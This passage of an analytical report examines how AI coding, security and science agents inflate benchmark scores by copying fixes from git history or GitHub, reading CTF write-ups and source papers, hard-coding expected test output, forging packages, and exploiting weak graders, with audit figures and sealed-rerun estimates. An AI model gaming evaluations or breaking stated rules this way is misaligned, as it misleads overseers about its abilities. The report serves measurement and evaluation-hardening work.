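Few of these overturned passes can be confidently attributed to reward hacking. Two of the *SWE-ABS* researchers examined 100 rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. They suggest that rewarding agents for passing tests in training encourages them to "teach to the test". That may be true, but the categories describe what was wrong with the code, not how the agent came to write it. An agent that misunderstands a bug can submit the same patch as one that only hides the symptom, and either could have written the Sympy patch that turned off the check.

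METR's maintainers judged more than correctness and could reject a patch for poor style alone. They reviewed patches for 95 tasks from three projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Their unadjusted acceptance rate was 34.9 points below the test pass rate. The adjusted gap of 24.2 points accounts for the original human fixes that they also rejected.

Minor objections do not seem to explain the whole difference. METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being acceptable. When it counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still about half their scores on the tests.

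Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review, so METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems with style and project conventions. The newest model in its sample is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures describe models from 2024 and 2025.

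Like any re-grading, these audits miss correct fixes that the agent copied. Wang and colleagues' program skips patches whose code is identical to the human fix, which made up 15 of the 133 passing patches in one group. A match doesn't prove copying, because some bugs have an obvious one-line solution and a model may remember the fixes for others from its training.

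## Code fixes copied from public repositories

In 2026, Cursor measured how often agents copy published fixes on SWE-Bench Pro. It audited the agents' traces, then reran the tasks with the main sources of the fixes blocked.

### Where an agent can find the fix

Each SWE-bench task is based on an accepted pull request that is public on GitHub, and SWE-Bench Pro follows the same design. An agent can copy the fix from GitHub or from a package registry such as PyPI.

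The fix may also be inside the test environment. Programmers record a project's history with git, a program that saves each change as a "commit". To prepare a task, the benchmark's developers download the project and reset its files to the commit just before the fix, but the reset doesn't delete the later commits. `git log` lists the history up to the current commit, while `git log --all` also covers other branches and tags, which can lead to the fix.

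*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026), a paper from Poolside, which trains coding models, describes an Ansible task in which an agent needed only three commands to find the fix and print it. A user had reported the flaw in SWE-Bench Pro the year before. Adams and co-authors also found it in Multi-SWE-bench and, in a milder form, in SWE-bench Multilingual, two benchmarks that extend the design to more programming languages.

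### Cursor's audit and sealed rerun

Cursor sells a coding agent and included Composer 2.5, a model it trains, in the study. It also maintains a private benchmark, CursorBench, and Jain recommends such benchmarks over public ones, so the company has an interest in showing that public scores are unreliable. But Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

Jain had an AI agent read 731 traces of Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, the same as the number of public tasks in the benchmark. The agent saw the problem statement and the full trace, but not whether the run had passed, so the result could not influence its judgement. It concluded that the model had retrieved the known answer in 63% of its successful runs.

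In 57% of all runs, the model found the accepted pull request or the corrected file online and copied the fix almost word for word. In 9% of all runs, it extracted the fix from the project history.

Some agents noticed that the bug they were asked to fix was old. One task in SWE-bench Multilingual uses a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug and searched for the fix. Another agent found a copy of the benchmark online that included the hidden tests and the original fix. A third obtained the hidden tests and wrote the error message they expected directly into its code, which combines looking up the answer with gaming the grader.

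Jain then repeated the benchmark in a sealed harness. Before the agent started, the harness replaced the project's history with a single commit, and it restored the original only for grading. It also blocked network access except to a list of package registries, so agents could still install the software a project needs.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% → 73.0% (14.1 points) | 91.16% → 82.03% (9.1 points) |
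| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% → 54.0% (20.7 points) | 79.15% → 71.60% (7.5 points) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum effort on Multilingual) | Drop of under 1 point | 76.33% → 76.06% (0.3 points) |

With 731 tasks, chance alone can easily shift the difference between two runs by about two points. The drops for Opus 4.8 and Composer on SWE-Bench Pro are far too large for chance to explain, while the drop for Opus 4.6 is indistinguishable from zero. Jain gives no audited share of copied fixes for Composer, but if sealing removed only copied fixes, at least 28% of Composer's passes on SWE-Bench Pro depended on them (a drop of 20.7 points from 74.7).

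Opus 4.8's score loss on SWE-bench Multilingual also varied with its effort setting. It lost between 3.8 and 5.2 points at the three lower settings, and 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest.

### How many copied fixes the model needed

Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, but only 37% of its passes were free of copying. Disqualifying the copied passes would cut its score to about 32% (0.871 × 0.37 = 0.322). The model scored 73% in the sealed rerun, which is the basis for the earlier estimate that it needed only about a quarter of the fixes it copied (q = 0.74).

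Sealing probably removed legitimate help as well as copied fixes. Cursor's harness deleted the whole history, including the part before the bug, which a programmer might read to learn why the code looks as it does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, removes only the history after the original bug report but blocks the network entirely, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Agents can also use the web legitimately, and Adams and colleagues did not want to discourage them from using GitHub to read the source code of a project's dependencies.

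Let l be the share of honest passes that sealing turns into failures. The drop then has two parts:

drop = u × (1 − q) + h × l

For Opus 4.8, h is 0.322 and u is 0.549. If sealing removed 5% of the model's honest passes, that would account for 1.6 of the 14.1 points, and q would be 0.77 instead of 0.74. At 10%, q would be 0.80. A moderate loss of help therefore changes the estimate only a little. The result for Opus 4.6 suggests that the loss was moderate, because that model lost less than a point on the same tasks under the same restrictions. However, Opus 4.6 may have used the web less overall.

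Other errors could make q too high. Package registries stayed open, and a later release of the project under repair would contain the fix. Jain describes the network control as "best-effort" and doesn't mention blocking such releases. Any copying that continued in the sealed harness would inflate both the 73% and q.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which describes a revised version of the benchmark from Scale AI and Reflection AI, measured q on the copied tasks themselves. While preparing the revision, the researchers found that an unnamed frontier model had copied fixes verbatim from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of them, which gives a q of 0.68. This is probably a little low because agents' results vary between runs, so rerunning only tasks that an agent has passed will produce some new failures even if nothing else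 changes. Cursor compared whole scores, where lucky passes on other tasks can offset such failures. The 0.68 is close to Cursor's 0.74, given how differently the two estimates were obtained.

The model may have been able to fix some of the bugs whose copied passes disappeared. Some tests require names or behaviour that the task description leaves out, and an agent can learn these from the original fix. Dan and colleagues list such missing requirements as the main defect in 141 of the 731 tasks. In one, vuls, a security scanner, had to report the names of installed Mac applications. The description implied that when vuls couldn't read an application's name, it should keep the folder name, `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample`. No agent they tried solved this task until they added the missing rule to the description. OpenAI saw a related effect with memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified,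 where models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass its underspecified tests.

The 14.1 points are still a reasonable estimate of score inflation, but they overstate how many of the bugs were beyond the model's ability.

### Prompts and model versions

The size of the drop also depends on the agent's instructions. Jain notes that the model tried to copy more often when told to keep working without stopping. Adams and colleagues took a version of Poolside's model that was especially prone to copying and added a sentence to its instructions forbidding online solutions to the task and code copied from other parts of the project's history. Copying decreased measurably but did not stop. Making the rule explicit also means that unclear instructions can't excuse an agent that copies.

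Jain concludes that reward hacking is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models. The score drops in Cursor's runs of Claude models support this, but other audits show a less regular pattern. Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, reviewed runs on SWE-Bench Pro and labelled a run "CHEATED" if the agent passed by reading the answer. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each received this label on more than 12% of their reviewed runs. This finding and Cursor's result for Opus 4.6 can both be right, although they seem to conflict. If 12% of all runs passed by copying, the score would fall by less than a point as long as the model could have solved more than eleven twelfths of those tasks unaided. Differences in harness and instructions may also have contributed.

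In a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Datacurve's Shi reported that Opus 4.6 tried to recover fixes from the git history in 25% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 18%. The talk did not include the exact number of runs. Gemini models averaged about 1%, and Shi saw no attempts by GPT models. Yet in Cursor's study, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost 3.8 and 3.4 points on SWE-bench Multilingual at their highest listed effort. If those models don't search the history, their drops must come from web lookups, the loss of legitimate help or chance.

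Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any model in Cursor's study, copied much less. When Dan and colleagues ran it with open network access, only 32 of 642 runs (5%) contacted a code-hosting site, and 25 of those downloaded the project the task came from. Cursor's auditor found web copying in 57% of Opus 4.8's runs. The contrast shows that one model's rate can't be assumed to hold for its successor, but it doesn't prove that the newer model is less inclined to copy, because the two studies used different harnesses and versions of the tasks.

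The nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with the history hidden and GitHub blocked, compared with 53.4% in Anthropic's own report. The harnesses differ, which can move a score by several points, but these scores show no sign of large inflation for that model.

### A weekend jump at Poolside

Poolside encountered copying while it was still training Laguna M.1. One Monday, its staff found that the training run's score on SWE-Bench Pro had improved by 20% over the weekend (Adams and colleagues appear to mean percentage points), to about 64%. That would have put the model at the top of the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly.

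The traces showed that the model was taking fixes from the project history. Poolside removed the later commits, but further review found agents looking for the same fixes on GitHub. In a task from Django, a web framework, one agent tried to download the project again and search its history for the name of the faulty component. When Poolside blocked GitHub, agents turned to package registries, web archives and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site. Many of these searches were clearly for the original fix, but some were harder to judge. In a task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, an agent had to reconstruct a program that renders images. It found a similar small renderer on a programmer's website and took ideas from it without copying the code. Adams and colleagues did not call this cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is part of software engineering.

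Poolside did not publish a score for the same version of the model with every route to the fixes closed, so it is unclear how much of the 20-point jump came from copying. The lack of similar gains elsewhere suggests most of it did. The company's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for the finished models from environments without the later history. A judging model and human reviewers checked those runs and found no significant reward hacking.

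Reinforcement learning can produce a jump like this, because copying the fix earns the same reward as repairing the bug, and training makes both more likely. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) shows this happening to another model, Qwen3-32B, trained in environments that still contained the repository's later commits. As training continued, commands such as `git log --all` became more common in its traces. The count is based on keywords, so it measures attempts to view the history, not successful copies.

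### CAISI's much lower rates

CAISI found almost no copying on SWE-bench Verified. It examined one run on each of 498 tasks for five models (o3, o4-mini, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528). Hamin and Edelman report that agents passed by looking up newer code in 0.1% of runs and by disabling checks in the code, a form of overfitting to the tests, in 0.2%. The counts, published by NIST, are two lookups, both by o3, and five cases of overfitting, all by o4-mini. In one of the five, the bug made an internal check fail when it shouldn't have, and o4-mini turned off the check instead of correcting the data that triggered it.

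CAISI's percentages are shares of all runs, whereas Cursor's 63% is a share of passes. As a share of all runs, Cursor's figure is about 55%, so the denominator explains very little of the difference. Network access doesn't explain it either, because CAISI's agents were also allowed to use the internet at the time. The agents could also read the commit history. Opus 4 opened some later commits, but CAISI never found it reading the fix for the bug it was working on.

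The gap between CAISI's and Cursor's rates is probably due mainly to the models they tested. CAISI's five models all date from 2025, while Opus 4.8 is a much more capable agent and ran at maximum effort. Cursor's near-zero drops for Opus 4.6 fit this explanation better than Datacurve's counts for the same model. The benchmarks and instructions also differed, and CAISI's method was stricter because people confirmed every case it counted. CAISI presents its rates as lower bounds because its search tool may have missed some cases. Even so, missed cases would have to outnumber confirmed lookups by several hundred to one to bring CAISI's rate close to Cursor's.

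### What developers have repaired

SWE-bench has since removed the later commit history from its official environments, with further cleanup in early 2026. Jain says Cursor's copies of the environments were older than this repair. Evaluators who use the current environments should see much less copying from the history, but the repair doesn't stop agents from copying fixes from the web, which was the source in most of Cursor's cases.

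When a repository's history is removed, agents can go online for the fix instead. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of OpenSWE, a collection of coding tasks used to train models, after its developers had cleaned the history. In 24 of 66 sessions, the agent fetched the project or the accepted change from GitHub. In SWE-rebench V2, another collection, agents used downloads from the network in 11 of the 19 runs that earned full reward.

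Blocking GitHub is awkward because the harness may need it to install software before the agent starts or to run the tests afterwards. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* opens the network for setup and grading, but while the agent is working, it can reach only the server that runs its model. Its developers also removed the fixes from the project history in every task.

In this closed environment, Dan and colleagues caught Gemini, Opus 5 and the open model Inkling forging software packages they couldn't download. The forged packages were outside the patch the agents were going to submit, so their work passed when the grader ran on the same machine and failed when it ran on a clean copy. The developers now grade every patch on a clean copy. Without that step, a sealed rerun could stop agents from copying fixes but still report an inflated score because they forged packages.

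None of these repairs deals with memorised fixes, a limit that Dan and colleagues acknowledge for their own benchmark.

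## Published answers to security challenges and science questions

Agents also find complete answers online to benchmark security challenges that end in a secret string and to benchmark research questions taken from scientific papers. People have often published worked solutions to both.

### Security challenges with published walkthroughs

In a capture-the-flag competition, teams attack vulnerable programs or break weak encryption to obtain a string called the flag. Afterwards, organisers and competitors often post step-by-step solutions, called write-ups, and some include the flag. The Cybench benchmark reuses challenges from past competitions with their original flags, so its grader accepts a flag copied from a write-up.

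For the Dreadnode study, Kouremetis and colleagues chose Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty challenges, 13 of them in cryptography, because leading models could plausibly solve them but not trivially. Each agent had a command line, Python, and tools for searching the web and fetching pages, and could work for up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. Each of the 22 models attempted every challenge three times, with different instructions about cheating each time, for 1,518 runs in total. A judging model and a pattern-matching program checked every trace, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements. The researchers excluded 23 runs by Grok 4.20 in which the model mostly stopped without attempting anything.

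When agents were given no instruction about cheating, 78 of their 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Twenty-one of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once, and the exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, passed no challenges. Of the 167 runs with an attempt to cheat, 161 involved a web search. In the other six, the agent only looked for the flag or the grading files on its own machine.

A published write-up can replace the whole task or supply one missing step. In a challenge called `sop`, the agent has to work out how a compiled program checks its input. Claude Opus 4.8 studied the program for about 37 messages, recognised the competition it came from, downloaded the official solutions and found the flag in a script. In `locktalk`, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a web server's access filter, then searched for a write-up and used a trick it had not tried to complete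 the attack. Changing the flag would have made the string copied in `sop` useless, but it would not have affected the `locktalk` run, where the agent copied a method.

### What stricter instructions changed

The "standard" instruction was the rule mentioned earlier against searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test system. The "severe" instruction warned the agents that the evaluation was monitored, listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure.

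| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Runs that passed | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Runs that passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

Cheating fell steeply under the standard instruction, but the pass rate hardly changed. Across the 21 models with results in both conditions, cheated passes fell by 45 and clean passes rose by 44, so the total went from 205 to 204.

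These results allow a closer estimate of inflation than the 15-point gap between passes and clean passes. Disqualifying cheated passes gives an upper bound on inflation, and that bound is tighter when agents cheat less because fewer passes are in doubt. The 21 models passed 42.4% of their runs without an instruction and 36.0% cleanly with the standard instruction, so their original scores were inflated by at most about 6 points. This assumes that the audit caught the cheating and that the instruction did not improve the agents' work in some other way. The severe condition gives a similar estimate of 5 to 7 points, depending on whether the 11 remaining cheated runs would have passed without cheating.

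For individual models, the difference between the two measures can be much larger. Without an instruction, GPT-5.4 passed 10 challenges, only 2 of them cleanly, and Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. With the standard instruction, it passed 11, 9 of them cleanly. Claude Sonnet 5, whose score was supposedly inflated threefold, went from 3 clean passes to 10 with the instruction. Disqualification also distorts the ranking. Without an instruction, Opus 4.8 ties for second place on passes but comes eighth on clean passes, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed about half as many challenges. With the standard instruction, Opus 4.8 has more clean passes than any other model.

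Each model attempted each challenge only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance can shift a model's result by about four challenges. The rises for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are larger than that. Opus 4.8 fell by more than that, from 20 challenges passed under the standard instruction to 14 under the severe one, without cheating in either. The threat of automatic failure may have discouraged legitimate steps, although with 22 models a few large differences could occur by chance.

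Eight models still had cheated passes under the severe instruction. Grok 4.20 cheated in three of its four passes. Runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which an agent searched its own machine for the flag or grading files rose from 15 to 20. Seven models did this for the first time. In seven runs, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. In one of these, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a write-up after working on a cryptography challenge for about 145 messages. It reasoned that it should not read the page, but opened it about 80 messages later and used the values in it.

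The effect of an instruction on the pass rate also depends on the benchmark. Kouremetis and colleagues cite CTFusion, another capture-the-flag study, in which an instruction not to cheat reduced the pass rate by 29% in relative terms. In their own study, the severe instruction reduced it by 12%, also in relative terms.

### Where a write-up made the difference

Models depended on the write-ups for five of the 23 challenges. No model passed any of these five cleanly when given no instruction, and they account for the entire net loss of 25 passes between the first condition and the severe one.

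| | No instruction | Severe instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Five challenges with no clean pass at first | 40 passes, 0 clean | 15 passes, 9 clean |
| The other 18 challenges | 170 passes, 132 clean | 170 passes, 165 clean |

On the other 18 challenges, cheated passes fell from 38 to 5 while total passes stayed the same. So q, the fraction of cheated passes that would have survived without the shortcut, must have been close to 1 on these challenges, meaning the models could have worked out most of the answers they looked up.

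Results varied across the five hard challenges. All six original passes on `frog-waf`, a web challenge, involved cheating, but five of the six passes under the severe instruction were clean. On three cryptography challenges (`partial-tenacity`, `robust-cbc` and `failproof`), all 20 original passes involved cheating, and 129 later runs under the two stricter instructions produced only one clean pass. For these three, q was close to zero, and the original passes provide almost no information about the models' skill at cryptography.

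Agents also tried to cheat most often on the five hard challenges, in 64% to 86% of runs without an instruction. This fits the traces above, in which agents turned to the web after their attempts had stalled. Choosing the five challenges by their first results exaggerates the contrast somewhat, since some may have had no clean pass by bad luck, but bad luck can't plausibly explain one clean pass in 129 runs on the three cryptography challenges.

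The same breakdown matters for claims that models have outgrown a benchmark. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, Anthropic reported near-100% pass rates on Cybench in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 without checking the traces, and called the benchmark "saturated". In their own runs, Opus 4.6 passed 20 of the 23 challenges without an instruction. Under the severe instruction it passed 18, 17 of them cleanly. Its high score was therefore mostly legitimate, but the benchmark still contained problems that it and other models could rarely solve without help.

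### Why earlier audits found much less

Earlier audits of Cybench found far less cheating. CAISI examined runs on 40 Cybench challenges and confirmed four cases in which an agent succeeded using an online solution, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Kouremetis and colleagues give CAISI's rate as about 0.3% of runs. The Meerkat audit found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. Stein, Brown and colleagues published that audit in April 2026 as *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*.

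Part of the spread comes from different denominators. CAISI's rate is a share of all runs, while Meerkat's is a share of passes. The Dreadnode results can be expressed either way:

| Audit | Cheated passes as a share of all runs | As a share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 0.3% | |
| Meerkat | | 3.4% |
| Dreadnode, no instruction | 15.4% | 37.1% |
| Dreadnode, severe instruction | 2.2% | 5.9% |

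On matching denominators, Dreadnode's rate without an instruction is still about 50 times CAISI's and 11 times Meerkat's.

Dreadnode used 23 medium-difficulty challenges, while CAISI used 40. If Dreadnode's models had also attempted the remaining 17 and never cheated on them, the share of all runs with cheating would have fallen from 15.4% to 8.9%. The choice of challenges therefore explains less than a factor of two in the difference between the two cheating rates.

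Kouremetis and colleagues point out that their definition of cheating, unlike Meerkat's, includes failed attempts and searches of the agent's own machine. Neither difference explains much of the gap between the two rates, because failed attempts are not passes and so do not enter the table, and only six runs involved a search of the machine alone. They also judge a web search by its intent, while Meerkat required a confirmed download of a write-up. This could matter more, because an agent may find nothing and then solve the challenge itself. But the 20 cheated passes on the three hardest cryptography challenges almost certainly depended on outside help, and they alone make up 9.5% of all passes, nearly three times Meerkat's rate.

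Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' default instructions may have suppressed cheating. This is plausible for Meerkat, whose 3.4% rate is close to the 5.9% that Dreadnode found under its severe instruction. Such instructions can't explain CAISI's low rate, because CAISI had not told its agents to avoid searching for flags.

CAISI's agents could reach the internet through the command line and Python. Dreadnode gave its agents a search tool, which makes a write-up much easier to find, but a search tool did little for older models. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a review of security benchmarks, reports that a better terminal and web search raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Cybench score from 17.5% to 20%, one more challenge out of 40, while GPT-4o's score fell.

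DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the only model that both CAISI and Dreadnode tested, and neither found it passing a challenge by cheating. This is weak evidence because the model passed nothing in Dreadnode's runs without an instruction. Still, the most likely explanation for most of the gap between their results is that Dreadnode combined newer models with a search tool. Separating the two effects would require running the older models with Dreadnode's tools.

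### The UK institute's security evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked for cheating in its own security evaluations. The tasks set explicit limits on what an agent may do, and AISI counts any attempt to exceed them as cheating, whether or not it succeeds. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that all five models it covers (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview) attempted to cheat in some runs. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the model it used to review the traces may have missed cases.

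The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating as 14.1%. In the Dreadnode study, the same model attempted to cheat in 56.5% of runs without an instruction, 30.4% with the standard instruction and 8.7% with the severe one. AISI's figure lies between the last two, about where one would expect for tasks with explicit rules, although the two studies used different tasks.

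Neither study found a clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each passed 19 of Dreadnode's challenges without an instruction, but Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat about three times as often (65.2% vs. 21.7%). AISI attributes such differences largely to how each model was trained. These results cover mostly recent models, so older models may have cheated less because they were worse at finding and using write-ups. NIST, however, describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models coding tasks that had been made impossible to solve honestly, and more capable models generally cheated more.

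Attempts to cheat do not necessarily affect AISI's published scores. AISI staff review traces by hand before publishing a capability result, and AISI knows of no successful cheating in its reported results. When asked about their actions, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them is a poor substitute for reviewing the traces.

### Research questions taken from papers

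Frontier Science, a benchmark that OpenAI released in December 2025, tests whether a model can do scientific research tasks. Many of its questions come from papers that an agent can find online. An agent that finds the source paper can use it as an answer key, because it contains the derivation or analysis that the agent is supposed to produce.

Shao and colleagues audited 480 runs each of GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Of the 960 runs, 494 passed, and HackDetect flagged 331 of those passes (67.0%) as misleading. The main reason was that agents had found the source paper and copied its solution. Fewer agents had used details supplied with the task that gave away something they were meant to infer, and in about 1% of passes the grading was at fault.

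In their abstract, Shao and colleagues give the result as 67.0% of Frontier Science traces, but this is a share of passing runs. They did not audit the failed runs, so they may have missed agents that searched for the paper without success. The flagged passes make up 34.5% of all 960 runs.

| Model | Passed | Passes flagged | Pass rate after disqualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% of runs | 65.0% | 20.6% |
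| Kimi-k2.6 | 44.0% of runs | 69.7% | 13.3% |

If the flags are right, the pass rate the benchmark was meant to measure lies between the rate with flagged runs disqualified and the reported rate. For GPT-5.5, the range is 21% to 59%, which is too wide to show how well the model does science. The two models rank in the same order at both ends, but the order could differ in between because one model may have needed the papers more than the other.

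The difference between the two flagged rates is small enough to be chance. Shao and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the benchmark rather than in one model. This is reasonable, because both models could find the papers and usually passed once they had found one. But two models are a small sample. In the Dreadnode runs without an instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each passed ten challenges, but only one of Gemini's passes involved cheating, compared with eight of GPT-5.4's, so a third model might copy much less on Frontier Science too.

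An agent may legitimately look up a method or a measured value in the literature, but the agents that Shao and colleagues flagged for transcription had found the answer to the question itself.

### What the gap of 0.447 measures

Shao and colleagues estimate how much the papers raised scores on Frontier Science with a gap G, which they report as 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1. They present the gap as the effect of removing access to the answer, and describe it as a comparison with runs on the same tasks in which the agent did not use the source.

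The averages that Shao and colleagues report suggest that the comparison was not paired by question. In a manually labelled subset, answers that closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average and the remaining answers scored 0.403, a difference of exactly 0.447. A paired comparison would subtract the scores question by question and then average the differences. This equals the difference between the two group averages if every question has the same weight in both groups, but generally not otherwise. Shao and colleagues don't show that the questions were balanced in this way, so it is safer to read 0.447 as comparing two groups of answers that may come from different questions.

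The gap could then overstate or understate the inflation. It would overstate it if agents found the papers mainly for well-known, easier problems, because they would have scored above 0.403 on those problems without the papers. It would understate it if agents searched mainly when stuck, as in the security challenges, because they would then have scored below 0.403 without the papers.

Grouping answers by how closely they match the paper causes a more serious problem. The paper contains a good answer, which is what the scoring rubric describes, so an agent that derives the result correctly will tend to produce an answer that resembles the paper. Suppose that no agent has web access. Half of the answers are good, resemble the paper and score 0.8, and the other half are poor, do not resemble it and score 0.4. The two groups differ by 0.4 even though no agent copied anything.

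Shao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.625 between scores and overlap with the source paper, but the same objection applies. Copying would produce this correlation, but so would a rubric that works as intended. The traces are better evidence because they show whether the agent opened the paper and what content it took.

To measure the inflation more directly, an auditor could have agents attempt each question several times with the source paper available and several times with it blocked, then compare the averages for each question. Without such a test, the audit provides good evidence that most passes involved a source paper but weak evidence of how far scores would fall without it. The comparison that produced the 0.447 gap also sets the lower end of the study's headline range of 0.45 to 1.00, so the claim that every measured gap was at least that large depends on it.

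### Answer keys in web-search benchmarks

BrowseComp is a benchmark that tests whether web-browsing agents can find information that is hard to locate. An agent succeeds legitimately if it finds the answer in a news archive, but not if it reads the answer in a published copy of the benchmark, because that skips the research.

Shao and colleagues audited 300 runs on an internal Tencent benchmark called Hy-BrowseComp Pro and flagged three (1.0%), none of which involved a published answer. This may reflect the benchmark more than the agents, since questions kept inside a company are less likely to have an answer key online. Public benchmarks are more exposed because developers often post the questions and answers on open sites such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

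In 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI measured this exposure in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. According to Kouremetis and colleagues' summary, search agents found the correct answers online for about 3% of benchmark questions. NIST adds that blocking Hugging Face lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

If blocking Hugging Face only removed answer keys, the 3% and 15% figures can't both describe the whole benchmark. Losing the answers to 3% of the questions can lower the overall score by at most 3 points, even if the agent then gets all of them wrong. Either Hugging Face also provided legitimate help, or the 15% drop applies only to the affected questions. The second explanation is more likely, and it would mean that the overall score fell by about 0.03 × 0.15, or less than half a point, and that the agents could still answer most of the affected questions without the key.

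A sealed rerun is harder to design for these benchmarks than for code repair. Coding tasks can run without an internet connection, but web research can't, so the evaluator has to block particular sites. The answers may also appear on sites the evaluator missed, and blocking a large site can remove pages that the agent was supposed to find.

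## Graders that give credit for work not done

An agent that copies an answer from a write-up or a paper still submits a correct answer, but agents can also earn credit without one if the grader checks too little or they can interfere with it. Researchers have shown that this is possible on nearly every popular benchmark they have examined. How often ordinary agents do it is much less clear. On web and desktop tasks, graders also make many mistakes that lower scores.

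### What an exploit program can reach

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of California, Berkeley, describes BenchJack, a program that searches agent benchmarks for grading flaws. BenchJack directs a coding agent to read the benchmark's code and find every point where the grader handles something that a tested model could influence. The agent compares these points with eight known types of flaw, then writes an exploit, a script that tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

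BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws across ten benchmarks, and its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On the tenth, a mixed collection of tasks called AgentBench, the exploit worked on all the database tasks but scored below 90% overall.

A month earlier, the same team had published an audit of eight benchmarks. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), an article in the trade magazine R&D World, the team's exploit program scored 100% on five of them and roughly 100% on a sixth. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a set of tasks in desktop software.

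A program built to exploit the faults reached these percentages, so they are upper bounds on how far the faults could inflate a score. They do not show what ordinary agents do. In the earlier formula for inflation, u × (1 − q), the exploit script has a u close to 1 and a q of 0, because it never tries to solve anything. An ordinary agent's u may be close to zero, and BenchJack does not measure it. The figures also depend on how well the program searches. The 73% for OSWorld was not the limit, since BenchJack got past 90% on it in May.

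The main faults differ between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Main fault that BenchJack exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| OSWorld | Desktop software | The grader trusts information that the agent can alter |
| WebArena | Websites | Reference answers are within reach, and text matching is too loose |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering | Reference answers are within reach, and the scoring logic has gaps |
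| AgentBench | Mixed | The grader runs material that the agent supplies |

The number of flaws is a poor guide to their effect on scores, because most of the 219 affect either one task or every task in a benchmark. One flaw in how a benchmark separates the agent from the grader can matter more than dozens of flaws in individual tasks. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post that presents the checklist from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describes a benchmark-wide flaw in SWE-Lancer, which tests agents on freelance programming jobs. SWE-Lancer did not store its test files securely, so an agent could overwrite them and pass everything.

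Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks, then ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. One round of repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. Three rounds brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

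Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified remained easy to exploit after the first round of fixes, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the benchmarks' design. If the agent's work can affect the environment in which the grader runs, a new check in the code only adds another thing for the agent to get around. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* changes the design by grading on a clean copy.

A result of zero means that BenchJack found no further exploits, which doesn't prove that none exist. A grader that rejected every submission would also have no exploitable tasks, so developers need to check that a repaired grader still accepts correct solutions. Graders for web tasks often reject correct solutions even before anyone tightens them.

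### Web and desktop tasks

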